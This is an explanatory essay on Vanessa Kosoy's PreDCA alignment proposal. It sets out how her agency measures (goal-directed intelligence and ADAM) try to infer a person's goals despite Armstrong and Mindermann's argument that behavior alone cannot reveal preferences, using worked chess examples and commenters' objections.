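# PreDCA: Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to infer a user's goals as those that make the user look most intelligent

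## Why behavior alone does not seem to show what an agent wants

PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) is Vanessa Kosoy's 2022 proposal for aligning AI with human wishes. An AI following the proposal would identify the person who created it, infer from that person's behavior what they want, and pursue that. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behavior can show what an agent wants without assumptions about how rational the agent is. Kosoy offers her definition of a person's goals as an answer to this argument.

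### Policies, goals and inverse reinforcement learning

According to the overview *PreDCA*, which draws on a talk by Kosoy, the AI should choose the policies that maximize its user's utility function. A policy, written π, gives an action for every history of observations and actions that an agent could meet, including those it never does. A chess player's policy, for example, covers every position that could arise on the board. A utility function, U, gives each outcome or history a number, which is higher the more the agent wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann instead use a reward function, R, which scores single steps, and the agent aims for a high total over time.

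In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down the reward and a program searches for a policy that earns a lot of it. Simple rewards written by hand can encourage the wrong behavior. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program learned to score highly by crashing around in circles without finishing the course. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes a person and looks for the reward function behind the person's behavior. Engineers often prefer this to plain imitation because a machine that has the goal can outperform the person it learned from and can pursue the goal in new surroundings.

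Most methods for inferring goals from behavior assume that people choose the best action, or that they err at random, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. But human mistakes follow patterns. If a chess player brings her queen out too early in game after game, a program that expects only random error will conclude that she likes doing so. To infer her goals correctly, the program also needs an accurate model of her mistakes, and it can't observe either directly.

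### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model the person's mistakes mathematically. Their world consists of states, a finite set of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of state and action. A policy assigns one action to every state. A state may record the whole history up to that point, so this agrees with the wider definition above. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π when p(R) = π.

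They then make the observer's job as easy as possible by supposing that the observer already knows the person's entire policy π and the environment. The observer only has to split π into the right p and R.

Suppose a club player mostly plays sound chess but, in one familiar kind of position, leaves her queen where her opponent can capture it. The natural explanation is that she wants to win and has a blind spot. This explanation pairs a goal with a way of choosing moves. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other such pairs, which they call degenerate, and each yields exactly the same moves.

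| Planner | Reward function | The chess player, so explained |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action she in fact takes, 0 for any other | She wants to make precisely the moves she makes, and she never errs. Losing the queen was the aim. |
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing at all. The moves come out by fixed habit. |
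| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action she in fact takes, 0 for any other | She detests precisely the moves she makes, and in every position she picks the one she detests. |

The greedy planner looks only one step ahead, but it counts as perfect here because she collects the full reward at every step, so planning further would gain nothing. A reward like this, which depends only on whether the agent does what it does anyway, is a copy reward. A utility function of the same kind is a copy utility function.

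### Why more observation does not help

The No Free Lunch result, named after a family of theorems on the limits of learning without assumptions, has a one-line proof. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π, because p can simply return π regardless of its input. So π does not rule out any reward function. The post *practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* points out that one also cannot learn an agent's rationality without assumptions about its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

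Researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity, in which several reward functions fit the behavior of one fully rational agent. Part of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the agent's order of preference. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal behavior across a wide enough class of environments can resolve the rest. For example, a rational player who wins all her games quickly may want wins or may want short games. If she is given a position in which the quickest finish is a draw, her choice will show which she wants.

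If we don't assume that the player is rational, the test position no longer shows what she wants. If she takes the draw, she may want short games, or she may want wins and have misjudged the position. Adding environments only adds entries to the policy, and there is still an indifferent planner, and a copy reward, that fits every entry in the larger policy.

The usual measure of how bad a wrong guess would be is regret. An AI's regret under a reward function R is the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the AI's own policy. In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved, for agents that see only a corrupted version of their reward, that every policy has some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann extend this result to an AI that does not know the human reward. Let R be the reward function for which the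 expected totals of the best and worst policies differ most, and let M be that difference, which is the largest regret possible. The expected total of any policy the AI follows lies between those two. Its distance from the higher total is its regret under R, and its distance from the lower total is its regret under the negated reward function, −R. The two regrets add up to M, so one of them is at least M/2.

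This bounds the worst case for an AI that knows nothing about the reward, but it doesn't show how likely that case is. A 2018 NeurIPS reviewer found little new in it after Everitt's theorem and advised the two authors to emphasize the result about simplicity.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

No Free Lunch results seldom cause problems in practice. Without assumptions, any number could follow 2, 4, 6, 8, but people expect 10 because they favor simple rules. Theorists formalize this preference with description complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a low K because a one-line program can print them, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. A simplicity prior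 is a starting probability distribution that favors objects with short programs. In the standard form, the Solomonoff prior, each additional bit of program length halves the weight.

One would expect such a prior to dispose of the player who longs to lose her queen in exactly that way. A reward function that covers her every move must be enormously long. So it is, but the planner that goes with it is tiny, and the prior weighs the pair as a whole. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof has three steps:

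1. Every compatible pair contains the policy, because applying p to R produces π. Hence no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
2. A few extra symbols turn a program for π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner the addition is "ignore the input and return π", together with a reward of zero. For the copy reward it is "1 if the action matches π, otherwise 0", together with a search for the largest value. The anti-greedy pair needs two minus signs more.
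3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a constant, c, longer than the shortest compatible pair there is.

Suppose that the player's policy takes a million bits and the wrapping takes 200. The copy reward and its planner then take at most 1,000,200 bits together, while no explanation of her play, including the sensible one, can take much less than a million. In Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal account of the same result, all of the complexity is in the reward in one case and all of it is in the planner in another, but the total stays the same.

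Negating both the reward and the planner in the sensible pair leaves the policy unchanged. In the negated pair, the player wants to lose, but her planner pursues the opposite of whatever goal she has, with the same blind spot. The two minus signs add very little complexity, so the prior cannot be relied on to separate a person's real reward from its exact reverse. An AI that made this mistake would maximize −R on her behalf and so choose the policy that is worst by her real reward, R.

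Both results depend on the programming language used to measure length. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which the single symbol 0 encodes the sensible pair and everything else is very long. They require a "reasonable" language, in which the wrapping operations are short, but leave how short to intuition. The size of c matters more than the word "comparable" suggests, because a difference of twenty bits changes the prior weight by a factor of about a million. The theory does not guarantee that this difference favors the sensible pair.

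Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to solve the problem. In an appendix, they add running time to program length, but this does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy it returns. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three standard pairs, but one could get around that rule by using the indifferent planner on some states and the copy reward on the rest.

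Two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behavior forever, yet an AI that maximized one would do very different things from an AI that maximized the other. In physics, by contrast, the choice between theories that make identical predictions doesn't matter for prediction. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No data will ever tell the two theories apart, and a physicist could use either one.

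### What remains a conjecture

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum, but not that the sensible pair is above it. Perhaps the shortest program for the player's policy works by computing what somebody with her blind spot would do to win. The sensible pair would then be among the shortest, and the copy reward, which is built on top of it, would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is unlikely, but they offer this view as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments.

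Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair of planner and reward function contains information beyond the person's policy. Human biases are detailed. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This detail makes the sensible pair long, but it makes the policy long too, so it doesn't show that the pair contains extra information. Their argument that it does is that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and within one person depending on the order of the questions. A sensible pair also specifies how far the person falls short of the best available reward in each state. For the degenerate pairs that shortfall is trivial, since it is always zero for the greedy and indifferent planners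 and one full unit at every step for the anti-greedy one. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple route from behavior to preferences without finding one.

The submitted version of the paper had a formal theorem at this point in the argument. The theorem assumed that the sensible pair's extra information is complex even given the policy. A reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified, but later accepted an explanation of it. The assumption is still the weakest part of the argument. It would be false if a short program could get from a policy to a believable goal, and Kosoy's measure of how intelligently a policy pursues a goal is an attempt at such a program.

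### The call for normative assumptions

Armstrong argued that ruling out a few absurd reward functions is not enough to identify the right one. A reader of his post had picked up a knife in his kitchen that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he suggested rejecting any reward function that ranks the stabbing above the sandwich. Armstrong replied that such exclusions are easy and take only a few bits of information, but that many other wrong reward functions would remain, a great many of them simpler than the right one. Anyone who kept excluding them would end up writing the right reward function by hand.

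He and Mindermann propose building in what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Observing behavior cannot supply these beliefs. The two reason that people must already share some of them, because the theorem applies to humans too, yet we judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. They hope that a small set would be enough and that the rest could be learned from data.

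One possible solution is to look inside the agent. Suppose a poker player, Alice, holds a full house and calls a bet from Bob, who can beat her only with four tens. She may want the money and call because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence has convinced her that he holds the tens. These rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. The program that produces the call would differ, because it would estimate her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. To see this difference in a human brain, we would have to assume which parts of the brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

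Even knowing exactly how an agent works does not always show what it wants. Armstrong imagines an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The agent may prefer the first button, in which case the switch makes it act against its wishes. It may prefer the second, in which case the switch lets it do what it wanted all along. Or the switch may change what it prefers. All three accounts fit the agent's program, even though the whole program is known.

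## Kosoy's answer: the goal that makes the behavior most intelligent

Kosoy agrees that every policy is optimal for some copy utility function. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a survey of her research program, she mentions Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behavior alone cannot reveal a utility function, and says she argues the opposite. She proposes looking at how hard it would be to match the agent's success. If a goal takes few bits to state, but only long and elaborate policies achieve it as well as the agent does, then on her account the agent is probably pursuing that goal. If the goal takes as many bits to state as the behavior, the behavior is no evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

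Kosoy has written this idea as a formula three times: in a forum comment on what she calls goal-directed intelligence, in the 2022 version for PreDCA, and in the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM) in 2023. In each version, an agency score, g, compares the complexity of the goal with the difficulty of matching the agent.

### Behavior that is more complex than its goal

In the forum comment, Kosoy asks whether a policy alone can show that an agent has goals, and what they are. Checking whether the policy is optimal for some utility function and some beliefs about the world can't settle this, because every policy passes that test. A utility function that rewards copying the policy makes it optimal, and so can a contrived belief. For example, the chess player may want to win and also believe that any move other than the one she makes would set off a catastrophe.

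Requiring a simple goal and simple beliefs would help, but the choice of programming language can change description complexity by up to an additive constant, so no particular number of bits is a natural limit. Kosoy therefore wants the policy to be much more complex than the goal and beliefs that explain it. This seems impossible at first, because the phrase "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" identifies the policy and is only slightly longer than the descriptions of the goal and beliefs.

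However, K measures the length of programs that produce the agent's actions. If the agent's beliefs are the Solomonoff prior, which covers every environment that a computer could simulate, then in general no program can compute the best policy. Programs can only approach it, and some policies do so well that no short program can match them. Kosoy first assumed that the definition would also need to penalize computing time and memory, then realized that it makes sense without those penalties.

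According to the definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ for which every policy π′ that expects at least as much utility as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

Here π′ is any alternative policy, and K is description complexity. The beliefs ζ are a probability distribution over environments, and ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far ζ departs from ζ₀. It is infinite if ζ assigns zero probability to anything that has positive probability under ζ₀.

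Kosoy includes D to stop anyone from hiding the policy in the beliefs, but it is a rather weak safeguard. Beliefs that mix the Solomonoff prior equally with the chess player's imagined catastrophes incur a penalty of at most one bit, however elaborate the catastrophes are. ADAM penalizes beliefs differently.

### An example with numbers

The formula is easier to follow if the observer already knows the agent's beliefs. Kosoy gives this simpler form in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*:

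g₀(π) = sup over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ]

The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π on U, given the known beliefs. For each candidate U, the observer finds the length of the shortest such policy and subtracts the length of U. The supremum, "sup", is the highest value the candidates reach or approach. The inferred goal is a candidate that reaches or comes close to this value.

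Suppose the chess player's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. The goal of winning takes 200 bits, and no policy shorter than 900 bits wins as often as she does. This goal then scores 900 − 200 = 700. The other 100 bits of her policy describe things that don't help her win, such as her blind spot.

To score the degenerate explanations, suppose also that a crude policy, such as always playing the first legal move, takes 10 bits. Suppose a constant utility function takes 10 bits too, as does each small addition to a program, such as a minus sign or the code that turns a policy into a copy utility function.

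| What the player supposedly wants | K(U) | Shortest policy that does at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | 200 | 900 | 700 |
| To make exactly the moves she makes (copy) | 1,010 | 1,000 | −10 |
| Nothing (constant utility) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| To lose (negated goal) | 210 | 10 | −200 |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes (negated copy) | 1,020 | 10 | −1,010 |

The copy utility function sets the hardest possible standard, since only her own policy fully meets it, but it takes just as many bits to state. Under the constant utility function, every policy does equally well, so the crude policy is enough. The negated goal fails because always playing the first legal move loses more reliably than she does, and the score also falls by the 210 bits of the goal. The negated copy does even worse, because every policy avoids her moves at least as well as she does.

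In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, shifting complexity between the planner and the reward leaves the total about the same. Kosoy's score has no separate planner. A utility function scores well only if the agent is good at pursuing it, and every bit needed to specify the function counts against it. Moving complexity from the planner into the goal therefore lowers the score.

This assumes that the agent is as competent as a simple goal can make it look. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to an observer who doesn't make that assumption. But the assumption is general, and it doesn't require a list of human biases or a perfect agent.

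Real chess would not produce these numbers. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible game, so the 900 bits would shrink to little more than the 200 bits of the goal. The example is realistic only if there is also a penalty for long computations, as in one variant in the forum comment.

### The wrapper objection

A commenter on Kosoy's forum post objected that a few lines of code can turn the program for any policy into a reward function that rewards doing exactly what the policy does. If every policy perfectly pursues a goal that takes only a few more bits to describe than the policy itself, the definition would seem unable to separate agents with goals from everything else.

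Kosoy replied that those few bits are a very large overhead, because the overhead should be far below zero. In the example, the goal of winning is 800 bits shorter than the player's policy, while the copy utility function is 10 bits longer.

The commenter then argued that such a gap can never arise. A few extra lines also turn a program for the copy reward back into the policy, by trying each action and choosing the one that has reward 1. Any trick that shortens the reward would therefore shorten the policy too, so the policy could never be much longer than the reward.

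Kosoy accepted this for the copy reward and said it is why her framework rejects that reward. The argument does not carry over to other rewards. If only checkmate is rewarded, trying out a single move doesn't show whether the player would make it, and a program that starts from the reward has to compute how to win.

The reply also means that some policies have practically no goal. If no utility function scores better than the copy one, the policy's score is about zero. Kosoy doesn't expect a rock to have any particular utility function. She expects the inferred goal to become more definite as the score rises, although her first conjecture about this turned out to be false.

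### The 2022 form and the choice of random policies

The PreDCA version measures difficulty by comparing the agent with random policies:

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[ U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G\*) ], with π drawn at random from ξ

G is the agent's program, and G\* is the policy that the program actually carries out. The agent's observations and actions cross ⌈G⌉, the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. U(⌈G⌉, π) is the utility the world would have if a program with policy π were inside that boundary. ξ is the distribution from which random policies are drawn. If a random policy has a one-in-eight chance of doing at least as well as the agent, g(G|U) is 3, and each halving of that chance adds 1.

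The formula comes from *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an article by Kosoy and Alexander Appel on how an agent can reason about the whole universe and the computations running in it. They use a loss function, where lower values are better, so their inequality is reversed. Their score depends on the agent's program as well as its policy, because a goal such as "maximize my own happiness" refers to whichever agent holds it.

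PreDCA then gives each utility function a probability:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[ U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G\*) ]

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The numerator is the usual simplicity prior. The denominator is the share of random policies that do as well as the agent, so a smaller share makes U more probable. The base-2 logarithm of the probability is g(G|U) − K(U) plus a constant. If one random policy in 2^900 wins as often as the chess player, the goal of winning again scores 900 − 200 = 700, which makes it about 2^700 times as probable as a goal that scores 0.

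PreDCA uses the same difference to judge how much of an agent a program is. A kitchen table perfectly satisfies a utility function that rewards being exactly that table, but that function is enormously long, so the table scores low.

The overview *PreDCA* does not specify ξ, and one reader pointed out that a uniform distribution would bring back the copy utility function. Suppose the player's policy consists of 10,000 choices between two moves, and every combination of choices is equally likely. A random policy then matches all of her choices with probability 2^(−10,000), so the copy utility function has a g of 10,000. Subtracting its length of about 1,000 bits gives a score of about 9,000. If 2,000 of her choices make no difference to whether she wins, at least 2^2,000 policies win as often as she does. The goal of winning then has a g of at most 8,000 and a score of at most 7,800, which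 is lower than the copy utility function's score.

The reader's condition was that the policy involve more choices than the number of bits needed to specify the person's brain. A second commenter thought the problem would arise even without this condition. They argued that each further action the utility function prescribes adds one symbol to its program, and so one bit to K(U), but divides the share of matching policies by N, the number of available actions. With more than two actions, the score would then grow without limit.

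The arithmetic is wrong, because naming one of N actions takes log₂ N bits. With eight actions, each further prescription adds three bits to both K(U) and g, so the score stays the same. The copy utility function scores higher only when a short program generates a long series of choices, as the player's 1,000 bits generate her 10,000 choices. So the first reader's condition is needed after all.

Both commenters' worry disappears if ξ is a simplicity prior, which *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* already recommends for the random policies and for the agent's beliefs. The player's own policy then has a weight of about 2^(−1,000), no matter how many choices it covers. A random policy has at least that chance of doing as well as hers, because it could be the same policy, so no utility function can have a g much above 1,000. The copy utility function is itself about 1,000 bits long, so subtracting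 its length from its g leaves about 0.

### ADAM

ADAM goes back to program length as the measure of difficulty, and it infers the agent's beliefs along with its goal:

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

M is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Machines differ in which programs are short on them, so each M has its own Solomonoff prior, ζ_M, and choosing M means choosing what the agent expects of the world. The minimum is over policies that do at least as well as π on U under the beliefs ζ_M. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that produces both U and M, so the bits needed to describe the player's imagined catastrophes now count toward it. A machine that builds her whole policy into its prior takes about as many bits to describe as the policy.

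Kosoy calls the definition tentative and lists four properties that are easy to check:

1. AIXI has an infinite score. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which maximizes expected utility under the Solomonoff prior. No computable policy can match it, so no finite program length is enough.
2. A computable policy scores at most about K(π), its own description complexity, because it is always one of the policies that do as well as itself. Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. For the chess player that would be 700 of 1,000.
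3. Computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores, and for some of them the score is about as large as the policy's complexity, so that nearly every bit contributes.
4. Switching the machine used to measure program length changes the score by no more than a constant.

The simpler score g₀ only partly has the last property. It is stable under changes to the language for measuring policies and goals, but only if the agent's assumed beliefs stay fixed.

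*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also describes a variant that uses the share of random policies, as in 2022, with a simplicity prior over them. Its score can't exceed ADAM's by more than a constant, because a single rival policy of 900 bits already makes up a share of about 2^(−900). Many longer rivals could increase the share and lower the score. Kosoy doesn't know whether the two measures always agree up to a constant. She slightly prefers ADAM because she can establish the third property for it, whereas for the variant she knows only that scores can be arbitrarily high.

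The second property implies that only a long program can produce a high-scoring policy. But a long program does not guarantee a high score. For example, a policy that picks its moves from a long table of coin tosses has a high K, but it probably serves no simple goal unusually well. Kosoy conjectures that if a program generates policies at random, their average score is at most the complexity of that program plus a constant. If she is right, policies generated by chance almost never score high.

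### Comparison with Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier defined the intelligence of a policy as the reward it can expect over all computable environments. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, set out Legg's formula, which amounts to

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν).

The sum is over environments ν, and V(π, ν) is π's expected total reward in ν. Simple environments get the most weight, and AIXI has the highest possible score.

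This measure can't reveal what an agent wants, because the reward is already one of the agent's observations. A player who is trying to lose would get a low score in an environment that rewards winning, however cleverly she lost. Kosoy instead searches all computable utility functions for the one that the agent serves best. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues later proposed a measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that adapts a maximum-entropy method from inverse reinforcement learning and can also start from a known utility function.

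Legg and Hutter's measure also depends heavily on the choice of universal Turing machine. On some machines, the shortest programs describe environments in which every action but one permanently ends all reward. AIXI would then repeat the one safe action forever, and the measure would rank this as the most intelligent behavior possible. Under Kosoy's score, a policy that always takes the same action can earn only a few bits, because a program of a few bits can produce it.

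## Whether the definition picks out what a person really wants

Kosoy's score rules out the copy utility function, but several other goals may score equally well. The goal with the highest score may also not be the person's own. Readers have raised both problems, and Kosoy has answered some of their objections.

### Two goals, one ideal policy

Kosoy started with the case where inference should be easiest, an agent with an infinite score. Suppose that the same policy is AIXI, the ideal agent, for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she conjectured that U₁ and U₂ must then be locally equivalent. This means that around every infinite history there is a neighborhood, containing all histories that share a long enough beginning with it, in which

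U₁ = αU₂ + β

for some constants α > 0 and β. Inside a neighborhood, the two functions rank all outcomes and all gambles alike. Kosoy didn't expect the same constants to work everywhere, because a small change in reward that happens only a few times may leave the best policy as it was.

One commenter doubted even this conjecture, because the winning strategy in Go would probably stay the same if some odd position were worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy replied that the conjecture was obviously false and gave a simpler counterexample. Let U₂ equal U₁, except that U₂ is zero after some action the ideal agent never takes. This doesn't change the utility of the agent's policy and can only make the avoided action less attractive, so the policy stays optimal. But after that action U₂ is constant while U₁ still varies, so no α and β can relate them.

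The chess player's goal is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose she never opens by advancing a rook's pawn. She may value any win, or only wins that don't start with that opening. Both goals fit all her moves. If an AI playing for her discovered that the rook's pawn opening wins by force, it would need to know which goal was hers to decide whether to play it.

The extra bits needed to state the exception don't always make the contrived goal score lower than plain winning. Suppose the exception takes 20 bits, so the contrived goal takes 220 bits and plain winning takes 200. If the shortest policy that does as well as she does is 900 bits long for both goals, winning scores 700 and the contrived goal scores 680. But if that 900-bit policy uses the rook's pawn opening, and the shortest policy that wins as often without it takes 930 bits, the contrived goal scores 930 − 220 = 710, which is higher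 than winning's 700.

Kosoy suggested four possible repairs:

1. Let utility depend only on the agent's observations and not on its actions.
2. Allow only instrumental reward functions, in which the reward depends on how future observations would respond to the agent's actions.
3. Compare the two utility functions only on histories that the policy can lead to. Kosoy warns that this may be too weak for an AI that is supposed to do better than the agent it learned from.
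4. Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it never takes. She doesn't know how to extend this to agents with finite scores.

She offers no proof for any of them, and in a note she later added to the conjecture, she says only that other versions might be true. As worded, the requirement that the policy be optimal even after actions the agent doesn't take does not exclude her own counterexample. Every continuation there is worth zero, so the agent's policy is trivially among the best. To exclude the counterexample, the requirement would have to be that the agent's policy is the only best one.

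Another commenter found a counterexample to the version in which utility depends only on observations. An agent chooses between actions a₁ and a₂ and sees either o₁ or o₂ at each step. Let k be the number of times it sees o₁ before the first o₂. Two utility functions, 1 − 2^(−k) and 1 − 3^(−k), both give an endless run of o₁ the value 1. The agent assigns a probability of 3/4 to a world in which a₁ always produces o₁ and a₂ always produces o₂. After a single o₁, a₁ is worth at least 0.69 by the first function and a₂ at most 0.63. By the second function, a₁ is worth at least 0.83 and a₂ at most 0.75. Action a₁ is also better after longer runs, so "always take a₁" is the best policy for both functions. But near the endless run, the factor α that scales the second function to the first would have to equal (3/2)^k for every large k, so it can't be constant.

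Longer runs score higher under both functions, but the functions can rank risky options differently. Suppose a helper could secure a run of exactly two, or take a gamble with a 60% chance of an endless run and a 40% chance of a run of one. The gamble scores higher under the first function, at 0.80 against 0.75, but the safe option scores higher under the second, at 0.89 against 0.87. The helper can't tell from the original agent's behavior which option it should choose.

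The commenter noted that this counterexample gives little evidence about highly intelligent agents, because "always take a₁" is such a simple policy that its score is only a few bits. The commenter suspected that the problem persists for agents with infinite scores but found it hard to construct a case, because no program can compute such an agent's policy.

### Short programs that play perfectly

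Description complexity ignores running time, so a short program that plays perfect chess by exhaustive search counts as simple. Its length limits how high the goal of winning can score for any player. If the program takes 250 bits, including 200 to specify that goal, then the goal can't score more than 50, whether the player is a beginner or a grandmaster. Kosoy has pointed out that the score has such a ceiling whenever utility depends on a finite number of steps.

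A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argued that open-ended goals have a similar problem. A program that approximates AIXI for a goal U, with a number n setting the precision, takes about c + K(U) + K(n) bits, where c covers the general method. An enormous n can have a tiny description. The Ackermann function A grows so fast that A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, yet specifying n = A(k, k) takes only about log₂ k bits plus a constant. Subtracting K(U) leaves a score for U of at most about c + log₂ k. If c is 300 and k is 1,000, an optimizer far beyond anything that could physically run scores about 310 on its own goal.

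Some other goal might give the same program a higher score. The commenter estimated that no goal could give it a score above 2c + log₂ k, or about 610 here. The estimate assumes that a program built to pursue a simpler goal would serve that goal at least as well as this program does. The commenter called the argument heuristic.

Kosoy accepted the point. She regards ADAM in its present form as a toy model and expects a realistic version to charge for computation as well as program length. Her earlier forum comment contains one such measure. It treats a policy as a machine with finite memory, whose steps a circuit computes and whose design a program writes. The measure combines five costs:

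- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, which stands for running time
- the memory the machine needs while running
- the time the program takes to write the circuit
- the memory the program needs to do so

For a trained AI system, writing the circuit corresponds to training and running it to use. Each penalty has a weight, and the times enter as logarithms. Trying all strings of n bits takes about 2^n steps, whose logarithm is n, so searching for an n-bit answer adds about as much to the penalty as storing it. If the exhaustive chess program takes 2^800 steps and each doubling of the steps adds one bit, its penalty rises from 250 to 1,050. A fast 900-bit program then once again has the lowest penalty among programs that match the club player, and winning, as a goal, scores close to 700.

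How heavily to penalize computation is a further choice. Kosoy thinks that raising the penalty can lower a score by no more than a constant, so an agent that counts as very intelligent under a light penalty also does under a heavy one. She eventually wants to base the measure on a "frugal universal prior", a simplicity prior over worlds rich enough to describe reality but simple enough for an agent to plan in. Finding one is an open problem in her research program.

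### Improving on an imperfect agent

Kosoy calls the AI's task superimitation, in which the AI receives a person's policy and pursues the same goal much more effectively. She sees a dilemma, because the goal presumably becomes fully definite only as the agent's intelligence score grows without limit, but an agent with such a score is already optimal and can't be improved on. At any finite score, mistakes about the goal may cancel out whatever the AI gains by pursuing it better.

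Her solution is to give the AI some advantage over the person, which could be more actions and observations, through what she calls an advantage mechanism. In one version, each of the AI's actions and observations translates into one of the person's, and the AI applies the person's utility function to the translated history. But an AI with the apparent experience of a person enjoying themselves is very different from a person enjoying themselves.

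In another version, the AI and the person act side by side, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a human and a machine share the human's reward. The AI in this version knows the person's entire policy in advance and sees everything the person sees. Kosoy objects that this is an experience machine, since the AI could satisfy a utility function about the person's observations by creating pleasant illusions. It is also unclear how to build an AI that can observe a person so completely. Even without these problems, she finds the approach disappointing, because an AI whose only advantage was better senses and limbs might not be able to compete with other AIs.

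Kosoy prefers to give the AI more computing power. She models this with a metacognitive agent, which can run programs and read their outputs as well as act on the outside world. The AI could run programs faster than the person, or run some that the person can't run at all. This could resolve the dilemma, because a person could be nearly optimal for a slow computer, which would make the goal definite, while a faster computer could still do better.

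But a player with a blind spot doesn't make the best use of even a slow computer. For such people, Kosoy would need a limit on how far the inferred goal can be from the real one. In 2022 she suspected that any ambiguity left at finite scores could be resolved arbitrarily, or perhaps by a cautious rule. An arbitrary choice is harmless if the tied goals recommend similar actions, but they don't in the rook's pawn example.

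### Human error and considered values

According to *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, human biases may be too numerous and too systematic for even a very capable framework to separate them from values. In the chess example, writing all the player's moves into her goal lowers the score, but writing in only her blind spot doesn't necessarily lower it, so the inferred goal could include the blind spot.

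Suppose the blind spot takes 60 bits to describe. The goal of winning while always leaving the queen exposed in that one familiar kind of position then takes 260 bits. A policy that serves this goal as well as she does must win as often as she does and share her blind spot, so the shortest such policy takes about 960 bits. The score is 960 − 260 = 700, the same as for winning alone.

Kosoy's view of irrationality suggests a partial answer. She argues that people recognize irrational behavior as irrational, and that learning about it changes what they do unless the mistake is too small to bother with. A complete policy includes what the player does after a coach explains her mistake. If the player then protects her queen, a desire to lose it no longer fits. But a desire to leave the queen exposed until somebody objects would fit, and the few extra bits could again appear on both sides of the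 subtraction.

A commenter on the PreDCA overview raised a related problem about the values people would hold on reflection. One candidate goal is human happiness measured by certain chemical states of the brain, and another is happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser, which wouldn't count brains kept blissful in vats. The chemical goal is probably simpler, and ordinary human behavior may serve both about equally well compared with other policies. If so, PreDCA would give the chemical goal a higher probability. If its description were 100 bits shorter and the two goals were equally hard to serve, it would be 2^100 times as probable.

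This objection's weak point is its assumption that both goals are equally hard to serve. If a person cared only about their own brain chemistry, a short policy of taking euphoric drugs at every opportunity might serve that goal better than their ordinary life does. The chemical goal would then score poorly, as the goal of losing does for the chess player. It is harder to think of a short policy that beats ordinary life when the goal is everyone's brain chemistry. Penalizing computation could also make matters worse, because the penalty applies to goals too, and working out what people would want after long reflection may take a lot of computing.

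Other critics deny that people have utility functions at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the view that people approximately maximize the satisfaction of preferences that a utility function could represent. For instance, a person may be unable to rank two careers, even if one starts to pay slightly more. A utility function can't represent this, because it would have to give the two careers equal value at first, and the raise would then break the tie.

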